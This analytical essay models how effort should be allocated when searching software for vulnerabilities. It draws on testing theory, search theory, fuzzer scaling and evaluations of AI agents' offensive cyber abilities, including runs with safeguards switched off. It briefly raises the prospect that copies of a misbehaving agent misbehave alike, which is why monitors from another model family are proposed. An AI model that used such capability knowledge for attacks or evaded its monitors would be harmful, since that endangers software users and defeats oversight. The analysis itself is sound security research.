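Software testers argued about a version of premise 4, the claim that experts' priors are unreliable, long before AI agents existed. Nobody can run a program on every possible input, so a tester has to choose some. In random testing, the tester picks inputs at random from all those the program accepts. In partition testing, the tester sorts the inputs into classes, each containing inputs the program should treat alike, and then tries at least one from each class. For a program that names types of triangle, one class might be equilateral triangles. The tester uses knowledge about the program to sort the inputs, which can come from its specification, its code or a programmer's worries.

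Two textbooks of the late 1970s disagreed about random testing. Myers called it "probably the poorest" way to design tests, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the whole later debate to this contradiction, which led Duran and Ntafos to compare random and guided testing by simulation in 1984.

### Random testing against partition testing

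Let θᵢ be the share of inputs in class *i* that make the program fail, and pᵢ the chance that a random input falls in that class. Then *n* random tests reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − Σpᵢθᵢ)ⁿ. Partition testing with one test in each class does so with probability 1 − Π(1 − θᵢ), where Π is the product over all classes. Duran and Ntafos generated programs with 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on nearly all inputs, and in the other classes it failed on fewer than 5% of them. These assumptions seem to favour partition testing, since a single test in a class where nearly all inputs fail almost always reveals a failure.

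Partition testing was only slightly more effective than random testing. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, so random testing was the better choice when running seven more tests took less effort than working out the classes.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this hard to believe and varied the settings of the same model. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. They also found that dividing the inputs does little by itself when failures are rare. If a program fails on one input in 100,000, sorting its inputs into 50 equally likely classes gains almost nothing, even if all the failures lie in one class, because a single test in that class will probably still miss them.

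Hamlet and Taylor then looked for conditions under which partition testing clearly outperforms random testing. In one simulation, 24 of the 25 classes were hidden, meaning that random inputs seldom reached them. Partition testing was clearly better when each hidden class had at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing on every input. When the chance was 1 in 1,000, random testing was significantly better. The division into classes was the same both times, so its value depended on whether the hidden classes contained failures. They concluded that the advantage of partition testing comes "only from increased sampling in regions where failures can occur".

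Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which puts extra tests on code that was written by the least experienced programmer, has failed before, was changed late in the project, or makes a designer uneasy. This is an expert prior in the sense of premise 4. They showed that such a prior would help if it were accurate, but did not measure how accurate programmers' suspicions are.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used proofs instead of simulation. A hypothetical program that accepts 10,000 different inputs and fails on 100 of them illustrates their findings. The tester can run 100 tests.

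| How the tester picks 100 inputs | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| At random | 63% |
| One from each of 100 equal classes, with one failing input in every class | 63% |
| One from each of 100 equal classes, with all failing inputs in one class | 100% |
| One from each of 100 classes, 99 of which hold a single harmless input | 1% |

Weyuker and Jeng proved that partition testing never does worse than random testing when all classes have the same size and get the same number of tests, and that the two are equal when the failures are spread evenly. The last row shows the danger of an uneven division, where the tester uses 99 tests on inputs that cannot fail and has one left for the 9,901 inputs that contain all the failures.

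Chen and Yu later extended the proof to classes of any size. Partition testing is certain to do at least as well as random testing, wherever the failures are, if and only if the number of tests in each class is proportional to the size of the class. Someone who doesn't know where failures lie therefore risks doing worse than random testing with any other allocation. Proportional allocation also gains little. In an experiment on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, which Chen and colleagues summarise, the refined form of this method improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

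Even slight knowledge of where failures are likely changes the best way to allocate tests. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) assumes that a tester can rank the classes by failure rate without knowing the rates themselves. Moving tests towards the higher-ranked classes then never lowers the chance of seeing at least one failure, and putting every test in the top class gives the best chance. Chan and colleagues point out that testers don't do this because a program may have several faults and they want to find them all. An attacker who needs only one way in has less reason to spread tests across classes.

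### When nobody knows the failure rates

The earlier proofs treated each class's failure rate as a fixed number, even if the tester did not know it. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, treated the rates as uncertain and found that the fixed-rate assumption had systematically favoured random testing. If the failure rates vary independently around the same average, partition testing at worst ties with random testing and at best is *k* times as likely to find a fault, where *k* is the number of classes.

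An invented example shows where the factor of *k* comes from. A program has ten classes of input, one of which contains nearly all the inputs. Each class has a 1% chance of being entirely broken and otherwise works on every input. Ten random tests almost all land in the big class, where every test after the first gives the same result, so the chance of finding a fault stays near 1%. Running one test in each class raises that chance to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also defended partition testing against part of the earlier criticism in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*.

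Gutjahr's result supports coverage more than it supports expertise. The tester in the example doesn't know which class is broken and gains only by not testing the same class twice. In this respect, partition testing is closer to giving each agent a different file, as Carlini and colleagues did, than to sending every agent to the component an expert favours. Agents that choose their own targets may resemble the ten random tests if their shared prior keeps leading them to the same part of the program.

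### How much time guidance may take

Most of these comparisons gave both methods the same number of tests and ignored the time spent choosing them. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Böhme and Paul asked how long choosing tests can take before random testing becomes the better method. They extended the analysis in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015).

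They assumed that random testing takes one unit of time per input and compared it with an ideal systematic method that takes *c* units per input, because it analyses the program first. The ideal method sorts the inputs into classes in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any, but it does not identify in advance which classes reveal errors. It tests one input from each class, in random order. A tester reaches confidence *x* when the classes tried so far contain a share *x* of all the program's inputs.

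When all *k* classes have the same size, the systematic method has to try *xk* classes, which takes time *cxk*. Random testing repeats some classes, so after *n* tests it has covered a share of about 1 − e^(−n/k), and it reaches *x* after about −*k* ln(1 − *x*) tests. The two times are equal when *c* = −ln(1 − *x*)/*x*, which is about 2 for 80% confidence and 4.65 for 99%.

For classes of any size, Böhme and Paul proved the bound

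c₀ ≲ 1/(e*x* − e*x*²), for 1 − 1/e ≤ *x* < 1.

Here c₀ is the most time the systematic method can spend per input, as a multiple of the time a random test takes, and still reach confidence *x* no later than random testing on average. The constant e is about 2.718, and ≲ means the bound is asymptotic and holds only approximately. At 90% confidence, the bound is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than about 41, or random testing is expected to reach that confidence first. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the program or the number of classes. So if the analysis takes longer on larger programs, there is some size beyond which random testing is more efficient, however good the analysis.

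Guided search is certainly less efficient than unguided search if its time per input exceeds the bound, but it can also be less efficient below the bound. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 37 times the time unguided search takes per input. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, with four different distributions of class sizes, the systematic method always lost its advantage before it took 7 times as long per input. A limit near 37 requires a program with very uneven class sizes, for instance one in which a single class holds about 97% of the inputs and a great many tiny classes share the rest. Real methods also sort inputs imperfectly, which reduces the extra time they can spend on each input and still be more efficient.

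Confidence is not what a vulnerability hunter wants, and Böhme and Paul gave another bound for the number of errors found in a fixed time *n*:

c₀ ≤ (*n*/*k*) / (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ),

where *k* is again the number of classes and *s* is the share of all inputs that lies in the smallest class containing an error. In their example, a program has 1,000 equal classes, of which 15 contain errors, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, random testing has found 8.2 errors on average and the systematic method 6. They draw level at 12 errors after 1,600 units, and from then on the systematic method leads.

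Random testing did far worse when most classes were tiny. In the most uneven simulation, it found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and a systematic method could spend up to 100 times as long on each input and still find as many. This matters for security because years of ordinary use and fuzzing tend to miss flaws that only a few strange inputs can trigger.

Since random testing does best early and systematic testing does best late, Böhme and Paul also designed a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing once finding the next new class is likely to take longer than *c*. With equal classes and *c* = 5, it switches after random testing has covered 80% of them.

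They also cite a result by Arcuri and colleagues that bears more directly on targeting. Some directed methods work on one part of a program until a test reaches it, then move on to the next. Random testing scales better than these methods as the number of parts grows, because it works on all the parts at once, so a hard part doesn't delay reaching the others.

### Optimal search with a prior

Partition testing mostly deals with searching without knowing which places are bad, while search theory assumes the searcher has some idea where the target is. Search theory grew out of the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War, and its founder, Bernard Koopman, published it in three papers, ending with *The Theory of Search* (1957). The searcher gives each place a probability of containing the target and has a limited amount of effort to spend. To get the highest chance of detection,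 the searcher puts each unit of effort where it adds most to that chance.

In the simplest version, an object is in one of several boxes. The searcher believes it is in box *i* with probability pᵢ. Looking in that box costs cᵢ dollars and finds the object with probability αᵢ if it is there. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* proves that if the reward is the same in every box, the best strategy at each step is either to look in a box with the largest αᵢpᵢ/cᵢ, which is the chance of success per dollar, or to give up. Each failed look lowers the probability that the object is in that box, so the box's ratio falls and another box eventually becomes the better choice.

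When effort can be divided finely, the best plan is less concentrated than one might guess. Suppose that effort *z* in the right place detects the target with probability 1 − e^(−z), the formula for a searcher who covers the ground at random. If the target is in place *i* with probability pᵢ, more effort there raises the chance of detection at a rate of pᵢe^(−zᵢ) per unit. The best plan makes this rate equal in every place that gets any effort. If two places both get effort and one is ten times as likely as the other, it therefore gets only ln 10, about 2.3, more units. According to a history published by INFORMS (2017), a professional society for operations research, Stone later found necessary and sufficient conditions for the best plan in much more general cases, including moving targets.

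All this takes the prior as given. *On the nonexistence of a genuinely optimal solution to the search problem* (2023) points out that the "optimal" plan maximises the analyst's subjective probability of detection, which need not match the true one. For example, a searcher might have three units of effort to divide between two places and be 90% sure the target is in the first. The "optimal" plan is then to spend about 2.6 units there and 0.4 on the other, and the searcher expects to succeed 87% of the time. Splitting the effort evenly succeeds 78% of the time, wherever the target is. If the target is actually 90% likely to be in the second place, the "optimal" plan succeeds only 39% of the time.

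In this example, the guided plan does 9 percentage points better than the even split when the prior is right and 39 points worse when it is backwards. The guided plan does better whenever the target is in the first place more than 75% of the time, so a searcher who estimates 90% can be quite overconfident and still benefit from guidance. For premise 4, it is therefore not enough that experts make mistakes; the mistakes must be large enough to outweigh the gains from guidance.

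### One flaw in 100 components

The cost and thoroughness of each inspection matter as much as the prior. Suppose one of a program's 100 components contains a flaw. A careful inspection costs $100 and detects the flaw, if the component has it, with probability 0.9. A shallow inspection costs $10 and detects it with probability 0.5. A budget of $1,000 pays for careful inspections of ten components or shallow inspections of all 100.

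Let *q* be the chance that the flaw is in one of the ten components an expert chooses. Careful inspection of those ten succeeds with probability 0.9*q*, and shallow inspection of everything succeeds with probability 0.5. Targeting is more likely to find the flaw only if *q* is greater than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Ten components picked at random would contain the flaw 10% of the time, so the expert's ten must be more than five times as likely to contain it.

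Now suppose the flaw is subtle and a shallow inspection detects it with probability 0.02. Scanning everything then succeeds 2% of the time. Careful inspection of ten components picked at random succeeds 9% of the time, so it does better without any expert knowledge.

Depth (how thoroughly a searcher looks) is therefore a separate variable from direction (where the searcher looks). In the rule for the boxes, αp/c, the prior *p* represents direction, and α/c is the chance of detection per dollar at a given depth. For the easier flaw, a shallow look gives 0.05*p* per dollar and a careful look gives 0.009*p*. For the subtle flaw, a shallow look gives only 0.002*p*.

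Comparisons between a cheap scan of a whole program and an expert's study of one component usually vary both where the search looks and how carefully it looks. If the scan finds more, the expert may have chosen the wrong component, or careful reading may find too few flaws of that kind to justify its cost. Separating these explanations would require running the cheap scan on the expert's component and the careful study on randomly chosen components. For the OpenSSL flaws that none of Fort's six models could detect, α was effectively zero, so telling the scanner exactly where to look would not have helped.

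The searcher can also combine the two approaches by using the expert's guidance to decide where to look more often, while keeping each look shallow. Suppose *q* is 0.7, with that probability spread evenly over the expert's ten components and the remaining 0.3 spread evenly over the other 90. Careful inspection of the ten succeeds 63% of the time. If repeated shallow looks at the easier flaw are independent, then under the search-theory rule, half the budget goes to five shallow looks at each of the ten, and the other half to one shallow look at each of 50 others. This plan succeeds 76% of the time.

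### Where the models fit agents poorly

The 76% figure assumes that runs are independent, which is often untrue of AI agents. A detection probability of 0.5 can mean that every run has an even chance of noticing the flaw, or that the model always notices half of all flaws of this kind and never notices the others. Ten looks in the right place succeed 99.9% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. If repeated looks add nothing, the mixed plan falls from 76% to 43%, and careful inspection of the expert's ten components is again the best of the three plans. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots as well as a prior, so real agents are likely to fall somewhere between the two cases. How quickly further runs stop helping therefore has to be measured.

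Results that favour random testing over partition testing also do not carry over directly to undirected agents. Random testing in Böhme and Paul's analysis picks every input with equal probability and spends no time on analysis, whereas an undirected agent analyses code on every run and starts with a strong prior.

The effort that guidance requires has also changed. In Böhme and Paul's terms, a systematic test takes longer than a random one because of the analysis behind it. When a model rates every file in a program before the search begins, the rating probably takes little computation compared with the runs that follow, which puts *c* only slightly above 1 and well below any of their limits. When human experts spend days choosing a component, *c* is higher. The theory therefore gives more reason to doubt slow human direction than quick direction by a model, provided that the model's ratings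 are any good.

Search theory also usually assumes that effort can be divided into amounts of any size. An agent's effort is harder to divide. A run that stops before the agent has understood the code may find nothing, so ten unfinished runs can be worth less than one finished run.

Most of these models also hold the chance of detection fixed, although agents learn during a run. An agent that has worked out how a program manages memory will inspect the next file better than it inspected the first. *Search with Improvements of Detection Rates* (1987) is an exception, because its searcher can divide effort between looking for an object and getting better at finding it in each box. This learning favours staying with one program, since knowledge of its memory management is of little use in another. It can also help an agent look more widely within that program. Claude's first find in GhostScript,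 for instance, changed both its prior about the rest of the code and its ability to recognise similar flaws. The box model leaves out this learning from a find, because its search ends when the object is found.

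## What further attempts and further agents add

If each run independently has probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1, the chance is 65% with ten runs and more than 99% with 50. Runs beyond a few times 1/*p* add little.

A program usually has many flaws, and *p* differs between them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, half with a *p* of 0.1 and half with a *p* of 0.0001, and each run costs $20.

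| Runs | Flaws found, on average | Cost of each additional flaw since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | $6 |
| 100 | 50 | $100 |
| 1,000 | 55 | $4,200 |
| 10,000 | 82 | $6,700 |
| 100,000 | 100 | $98,000 |

The first 100 runs find the easy half of the flaws, and the next 900 find only about four more. That leaves 45 flaws, though someone who stopped there might think the program was nearly clean. Between 1,000 and 10,000 runs the search finds another 27, because the hard flaws start to turn up in numbers only when *n* approaches 1/*p* for those flaws. A long stretch with few new flaws is therefore good evidence that this searcher has found the flaws that are easy for it, but it reveals little about harder ones.

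Real targets also differ widely in difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, gives results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. The model did better on Hard than on Medium, so human difficulty labels are only a rough guide to *p*. The averages also don't show how much repeated attempts would help, because the model may always solve some Hard challenges and never solve the others.

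### More machines for the same fuzzer

Before AI agents could do this work, Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how a fuzzer's yield grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They tested 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz for six hours each, with four repetitions. They also tested 25 programs from a Google test suite, each with at least one known vulnerability, with 20 repetitions.

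Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines rather than running the fuzzers on them. They recorded when each discovery happened and divided that time by the number of machines, so a flaw found after eight minutes on one machine counted as found after one minute on eight. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so finding new ones at a steady rate would require exponentially more machines. On the test suite, a straight line plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines explained at least 97% of the variation in the results. Results for the six large programs in a third group often fell below the straight line. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

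Known flaws behaved differently. 512 machines would take less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This follows almost directly from dividing the time by the number of machines, so it is closer to an assumption than a discovery. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new with 25,000 machines, then rents 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

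The formula for repeated runs explains the straight line. A flaw's chance of discovery climbs from near zero to near one when *n* is around 1/*p*. Suppose each halving of *p* covers the same number of flaws, so that as many have a *p* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000. Each doubling of *n* then brings the same number of additional flaws within reach. Böhme and Falk simulated programs with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 flaws of widely varying difficulty, and the straight line emerged as the number of flaws grew. They point out that the law fails if only one flaw is left or all are equally easy to find.

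*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which the amount of code that fuzzers reached also grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

Breunig concluded from the AI results of April 2026 that defenders must spend more on finding exploits than attackers do. The law implies that outspending attackers reduces the number of flaws they can expect to find, but never to zero. If a defender runs a fuzzer and repairs everything it finds, an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for just as long can expect as many new flaws as one doubling of effort yields. An attacker who spends a tenth as much can expect about a seventh of that number.

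If each doubling of the budget for one program adds only about the same number of flaws, a searcher who will accept a flaw in any program does better to spend the second half of the budget on a program nobody has searched. One practitioner whom Böhme and Falk quote concluded that "fuzzing everything a little" works well, and they agree that a small effort finds most of the vulnerabilities in a program that nobody has fuzzed. Other practitioners replied that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, because a better fuzzer raises *p*. An AI agent that reads the code is an extreme case, since a flaw that a fuzzer would hit once in a billion inputs may be obvious to it. Agents therefore may not follow the same curve as fuzzers.

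### Longer attempts and token budgets

The best measurements for AI models come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and they concern the length of each attempt, not the number of attempts. AISI gives a model a task known to have a solution, caps the tokens it may use, and records when each attempt succeeds.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found a curve much like the fuzzers'. Each doubling of the budget, up to 50 million tokens, added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so tight caps saved evaluators little money and led them to underestimate the models. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared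 seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the budget, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and did not level off.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) applied a more formal test in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They measured a model's gain over the last doubling of tokens before its limit and converted it into percentage points per tenfold increase. They counted a curve as still rising if the result was at least one point. The test is lenient, since a gain of about 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to pass.

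By this standard, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string. On AISI's 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stalled early in the attack, probably because the later steps were too hard for it. The newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the steps.

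That last result does not quite fit what AISI had written a month earlier. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, "especially for recent models". The version of Mythos Preview in both publications was newer than the one Breunig read about, and it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. Its performance levelled off below the maximum, so a larger budget might still have helped in some runs, but on average the last doubling had added almost nothing.

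In December 2026 AISI published results on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's count at 12 out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

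A model that succeeds every time gains nothing from a thirteenth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but that is compatible with a small but nonzero *p*, so many more attempts might eventually have worked. Changing the model, however, raised *p* from near zero to near one within a single generation.

For most of the models and security tasks that AISI has measured, the curve had not levelled off at the largest budgets. The newest models now solve many of the tasks every time, which leaves less room to measure improvement. These results don't show that the curve also keeps rising when agents look for bugs in real code. AISI's tasks all have solutions, and the model gets an automatic signal when it finds one, whereas someone searching real code doesn't know whether there is anything left to find. The Decoder, which covered AISI's work in July 2026, notes that extra tokens help most where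 agents can check their own work, for instance by running code, and barely help where feedback is missing or late. Long attempts may therefore help more in finding memory errors, which a detector confirms at once, than in finding logic flaws.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A budget of 50 million tokens allows one attempt of that length or 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each. In an illustration from AISI, a model's success rate is 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If the short attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is 72%, compared with 30% for the single long attempt. But the model might instead always solve one task in 20 at 2 million tokens and never solve the others at that length. Then 25 short attempts still succeed only 5% of the time, and the long attempt is six times as likely to succeed.

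On five non-security benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 67% | 70% |
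| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 63% | 65% |

Ten attempts helped a lot on questions that a model answers from knowledge, but much less on work with tools. On TerminalBench, ten attempts beat one only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because each attempt has to be long enough to make progress. The gain also shrank with newer models. Three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one, though that comparison used only 12 problems. Searching code for flaws is more like working with tools than answering from knowledge, so these results give some reason to doubt that thousands of brief runs are the best use of a strong model. McFadyen and colleagues did not run this comparison on security tasks.

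An attempt can also be too long. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at different limits on attempt length. As the limit increased, this cost fell at first because models had time to finish, then rose because the extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. An attempt can go wrong through repetition, which more tokens would prolong. On three of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks, when nobody told the model whether its answers were right, 92% to 100% of attempts ended because it kept submitting the same answer in different words.

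### How many independent attempts a thousand runs contain

Runs of one model on one program are correlated because the model and the flaws stay the same. In the invented program with 100 flaws, for example, a run has on average a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. If every flaw had exactly that chance, 14 runs would find half of them and 100 runs would find 99%. But because some flaws are easier to find than others, finding half takes about 50 runs, and 1,000 runs find only as many flaws as about 15 would if all were equally hard.

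In this example, the correlation between two runs, meaning their tendency to find and miss the same flaws, is only 0.05, where 1 means they always agree. A correlation that small would be easy to overlook in a handful of runs, but it makes a thousand runs worth only 15 independent ones.

Some of the correlation comes from the program, because certain flaws are hard for everybody to find. The rest comes from similarities between the searchers, and copies of one model have a lot in common. Anthropic attributes any difference between two agents to their context, their tools and the underlying model, so agents that are alike in all three will act alike, even when they have a huge range of actions to choose from. Of 30 game-building agents, 18 picked the same name for their line of work, and all 18 had started at the same time on the same model. Even if the other 12 each picked a different name,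 the 30 agents produced only 13 distinct names.

A shared name does no harm by itself, but Anthropic also describes agents making similar choices and failing in similar ways. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. In another group, more than half the agents chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Likewise, if one agent misreads a piece of code during a search, a hundred copies may make the same mistake.

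Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, is also worried about this similarity, because if one agent starts to misbehave in some situation, its copies probably will too. Anderson therefore wants the models that monitor agents to come from a different family. The same reasoning applies to search, where a second model may find weaknesses that the first one misses. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a staging version of its own systems, all of them found something worth repairing, but they had different strengths.

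It is still unclear how many distinct attempts a thousand runs on real code amount to. Anthropic's examples concern names, stories and projects, and two agents that start alike can diverge once they have read different files. Measuring how often two runs of one model on the same program report the same flaw would settle the question, but none of these experiments did so.

### Curl after the earlier scanners

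Mythos Preview produced five reports on curl, and according to Epoch AI, one was a low-severity vulnerability and four were false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concluded more broadly that the earlier AI tools seemed to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

The formula predicts a low yield after so much scanning, even for a very good searcher. In the invented program, the first ten runs find about 33 flaws. After 100 runs, with every flaw they found repaired, the next ten runs find 0.05 flaws on average, using the same model at the same price. Anyone who compared the two results without knowing the program's history would think the later runs used a much weaker model. Curl was therefore a hard test of Mythos Preview, but the result can't distinguish a weak searcher from a strong one that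 started after most of the flaws had been fixed.

The rest of Epoch AI's conclusion has not held up. Within months, other people using other tools found dozens more vulnerabilities in curl. The earlier scanners had exhausted what similar tools could easily find, and perhaps what Mythos Preview could find in that particular scan, but they had not found every vulnerability in curl. The later finds don't show what more runs of Mythos Preview would have added, because the searchers, the tools and some of the code had changed.

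### Forty-five agents with a shared forum

If copies of a model tend to repeat each other, letting them communicate might help them divide the work. A preliminary fuzzing experiment offers some support for this idea. Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers at once, and those that shared their useful inputs covered far more code than those that did not. Without sharing, modern fuzzers benefited little more from running 32 at once than simple fuzzers that learned nothing from earlier inputs.

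Anthropic tried something similar in August 2026 with the 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and a separate agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, other agents worked alone in places that people had assigned, which is Anthropic's usual method.

| Mythos Preview | 45 agents with a forum | Separately assigned agents |
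|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Anywhere in the 15 projects | Assigned places in the core directories |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Found by both | 12 | 12 |

The group found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token. A group running the older Opus 4.8 found 41, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. Anthropic counts only the tokens that models wrote, while AISI's budgets also include the tokens that models read, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

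Most of the threefold advantage comes from where the agents looked. Roughly half of the 266 finds were outside the core directories. Excluding them leaves about 133, or one for every 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on that basis. Anderson also reads the result as showing similar yields per token for groups and individual agents.

That reading may be slightly unfair to the group. The calculation leaves out what the agents found outside the core directories but still counts the tokens they used there. If they used about half of their tokens outside those directories, they also needed only about 100,000 tokens for each vulnerability inside them, and the threefold advantage remains. Anthropic doesn't report how the tokens were divided. The two methods also used very different numbers of tokens, and nobody knows what the assigned agents would have found with another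 20 million.

Unlike the agents in the other method, the group could both choose where to search and communicate. Without a third set of agents that chose freely but did not communicate, we cannot tell from the experiment how much each difference contributed. Free choice best fits Anthropic's account. The group could search wherever it expected vulnerabilities to be easiest to find, and much of that code was in places where people had not thought to send an agent. This helps someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible, but not someone who cares only about the core code. Anthropic gives no breakdown by severity, so the flaws found outside the core may matter less, or they may be just as serious but neglected.

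Free choice also explains why the agents kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate to the end, without the flattening that the formula predicts for repeated runs on the same code. They used 27 million tokens over 15 projects, which is under 2 million per project, and they could move on when they stopped finding flaws in one place. They also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have raised their chances as they went along. The constant rate shows that returns had not started to diminish by 27 million tokens, but it doesn't show at what point they would.

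The small overlap also supports this. The assigned agents found nine vulnerabilities that the group missed, even though the group used four times as many tokens and was free to search the same directories. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. Assignment seems to have sent agents to code they would not have chosen themselves, and some of that code had flaws.

Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated search of this kind will come to dominate uncoordinated brute force. The evidence so far is mostly how the group behaved, including its tools and specialists, because free choice can explain its clearest numerical advantage. Searching for flaws is also unusually easy to share, because an agent that misses a bug does not disrupt the others' work. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping out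 of each other's files. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for and may have to combine several small flaws into one exploit. Coordination would then be more valuable for building exploits than for finding single flaws, which was all the 45 agents had to do.

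## Experiments that compare broad and narrow search

The 45-agent experiment can't isolate the effect of searching more widely. A few other experiments varied the width of a search more deliberately, and the earliest used people.

### Two programs or a thousand

In *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (USENIX Security 2020), Nosco, Marrero and colleagues argued that hackers have a "cognitive bias" towards picking one program and putting a lot of effort into it before seeing any sign that it has flaws. They called this depth-first search. In their alternative, breadth-first search, people do just enough work on each of many programs to let a fuzzer run on it, then move on to the next.

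In November 2019, the researchers divided twelve volunteers from the US military's Cyber Command into two teams of six with similar experience. Most applicants had been hacking for less than a year. After a day of training, one team worked depth-first for four days while the other worked breadth-first, and then they swapped.

All the software came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. In the depth-first week, a team had two programs that accept network connections by default, a web server and a remote-login server. In the breadth-first week, it could choose from about 1,000 other packages, and its leader encouraged people to pick programs they could deal with in two hours and to give up quickly. The teams mainly produced fuzzing targets, which connect a fuzzer to a program. The researchers ran each target for 24 hours in three separate trials and used a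 tool to count the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Fuzzing targets built | Bugs in each of three trials |
|---|---|---|
| A, depth-first (week 1) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| A, breadth-first (week 2) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B, breadth-first (week 1) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| B, depth-first (week 2) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Both teams found about eleven times as many bugs working breadth-first as depth-first. Practice can't explain this, because team B worked depth-first in its second week and did far worse. Together the teams built five times as many fuzzing targets breadth-first (103 against 20), and each target produced about twice as many bugs. The breadth-first bugs also looked more dangerous. In its breadth-first week, each team found several flaws that let a program write outside its own memory, but neither found any in its depth-first week. With so few people, the statistical evidence is weak. None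 of the three separate comparisons met the researchers' threshold for significance, though the combined one did easily (p = 0.002).

Nosco and colleagues accept the objection that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two, but argue that this is why breadth-first search works. They point out that real systems also offer a choice of many programs, and that committing to one is not the easiest way to find bugs. Their argument holds for someone who will accept a bug anywhere, but not for someone who needs a way into a specific target, such as the login server.

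The experiment also counted bugs without scoring how serious each one was, which the researchers suggest later studies do. Their formula for choosing a target multiplies the likelihood of success by its value, then subtracts the time and skill needed. They measured something close to likelihood but did not measure value. A flaw in a login server that runs on every router by default might be worth more than dozens of flaws in optional packages.

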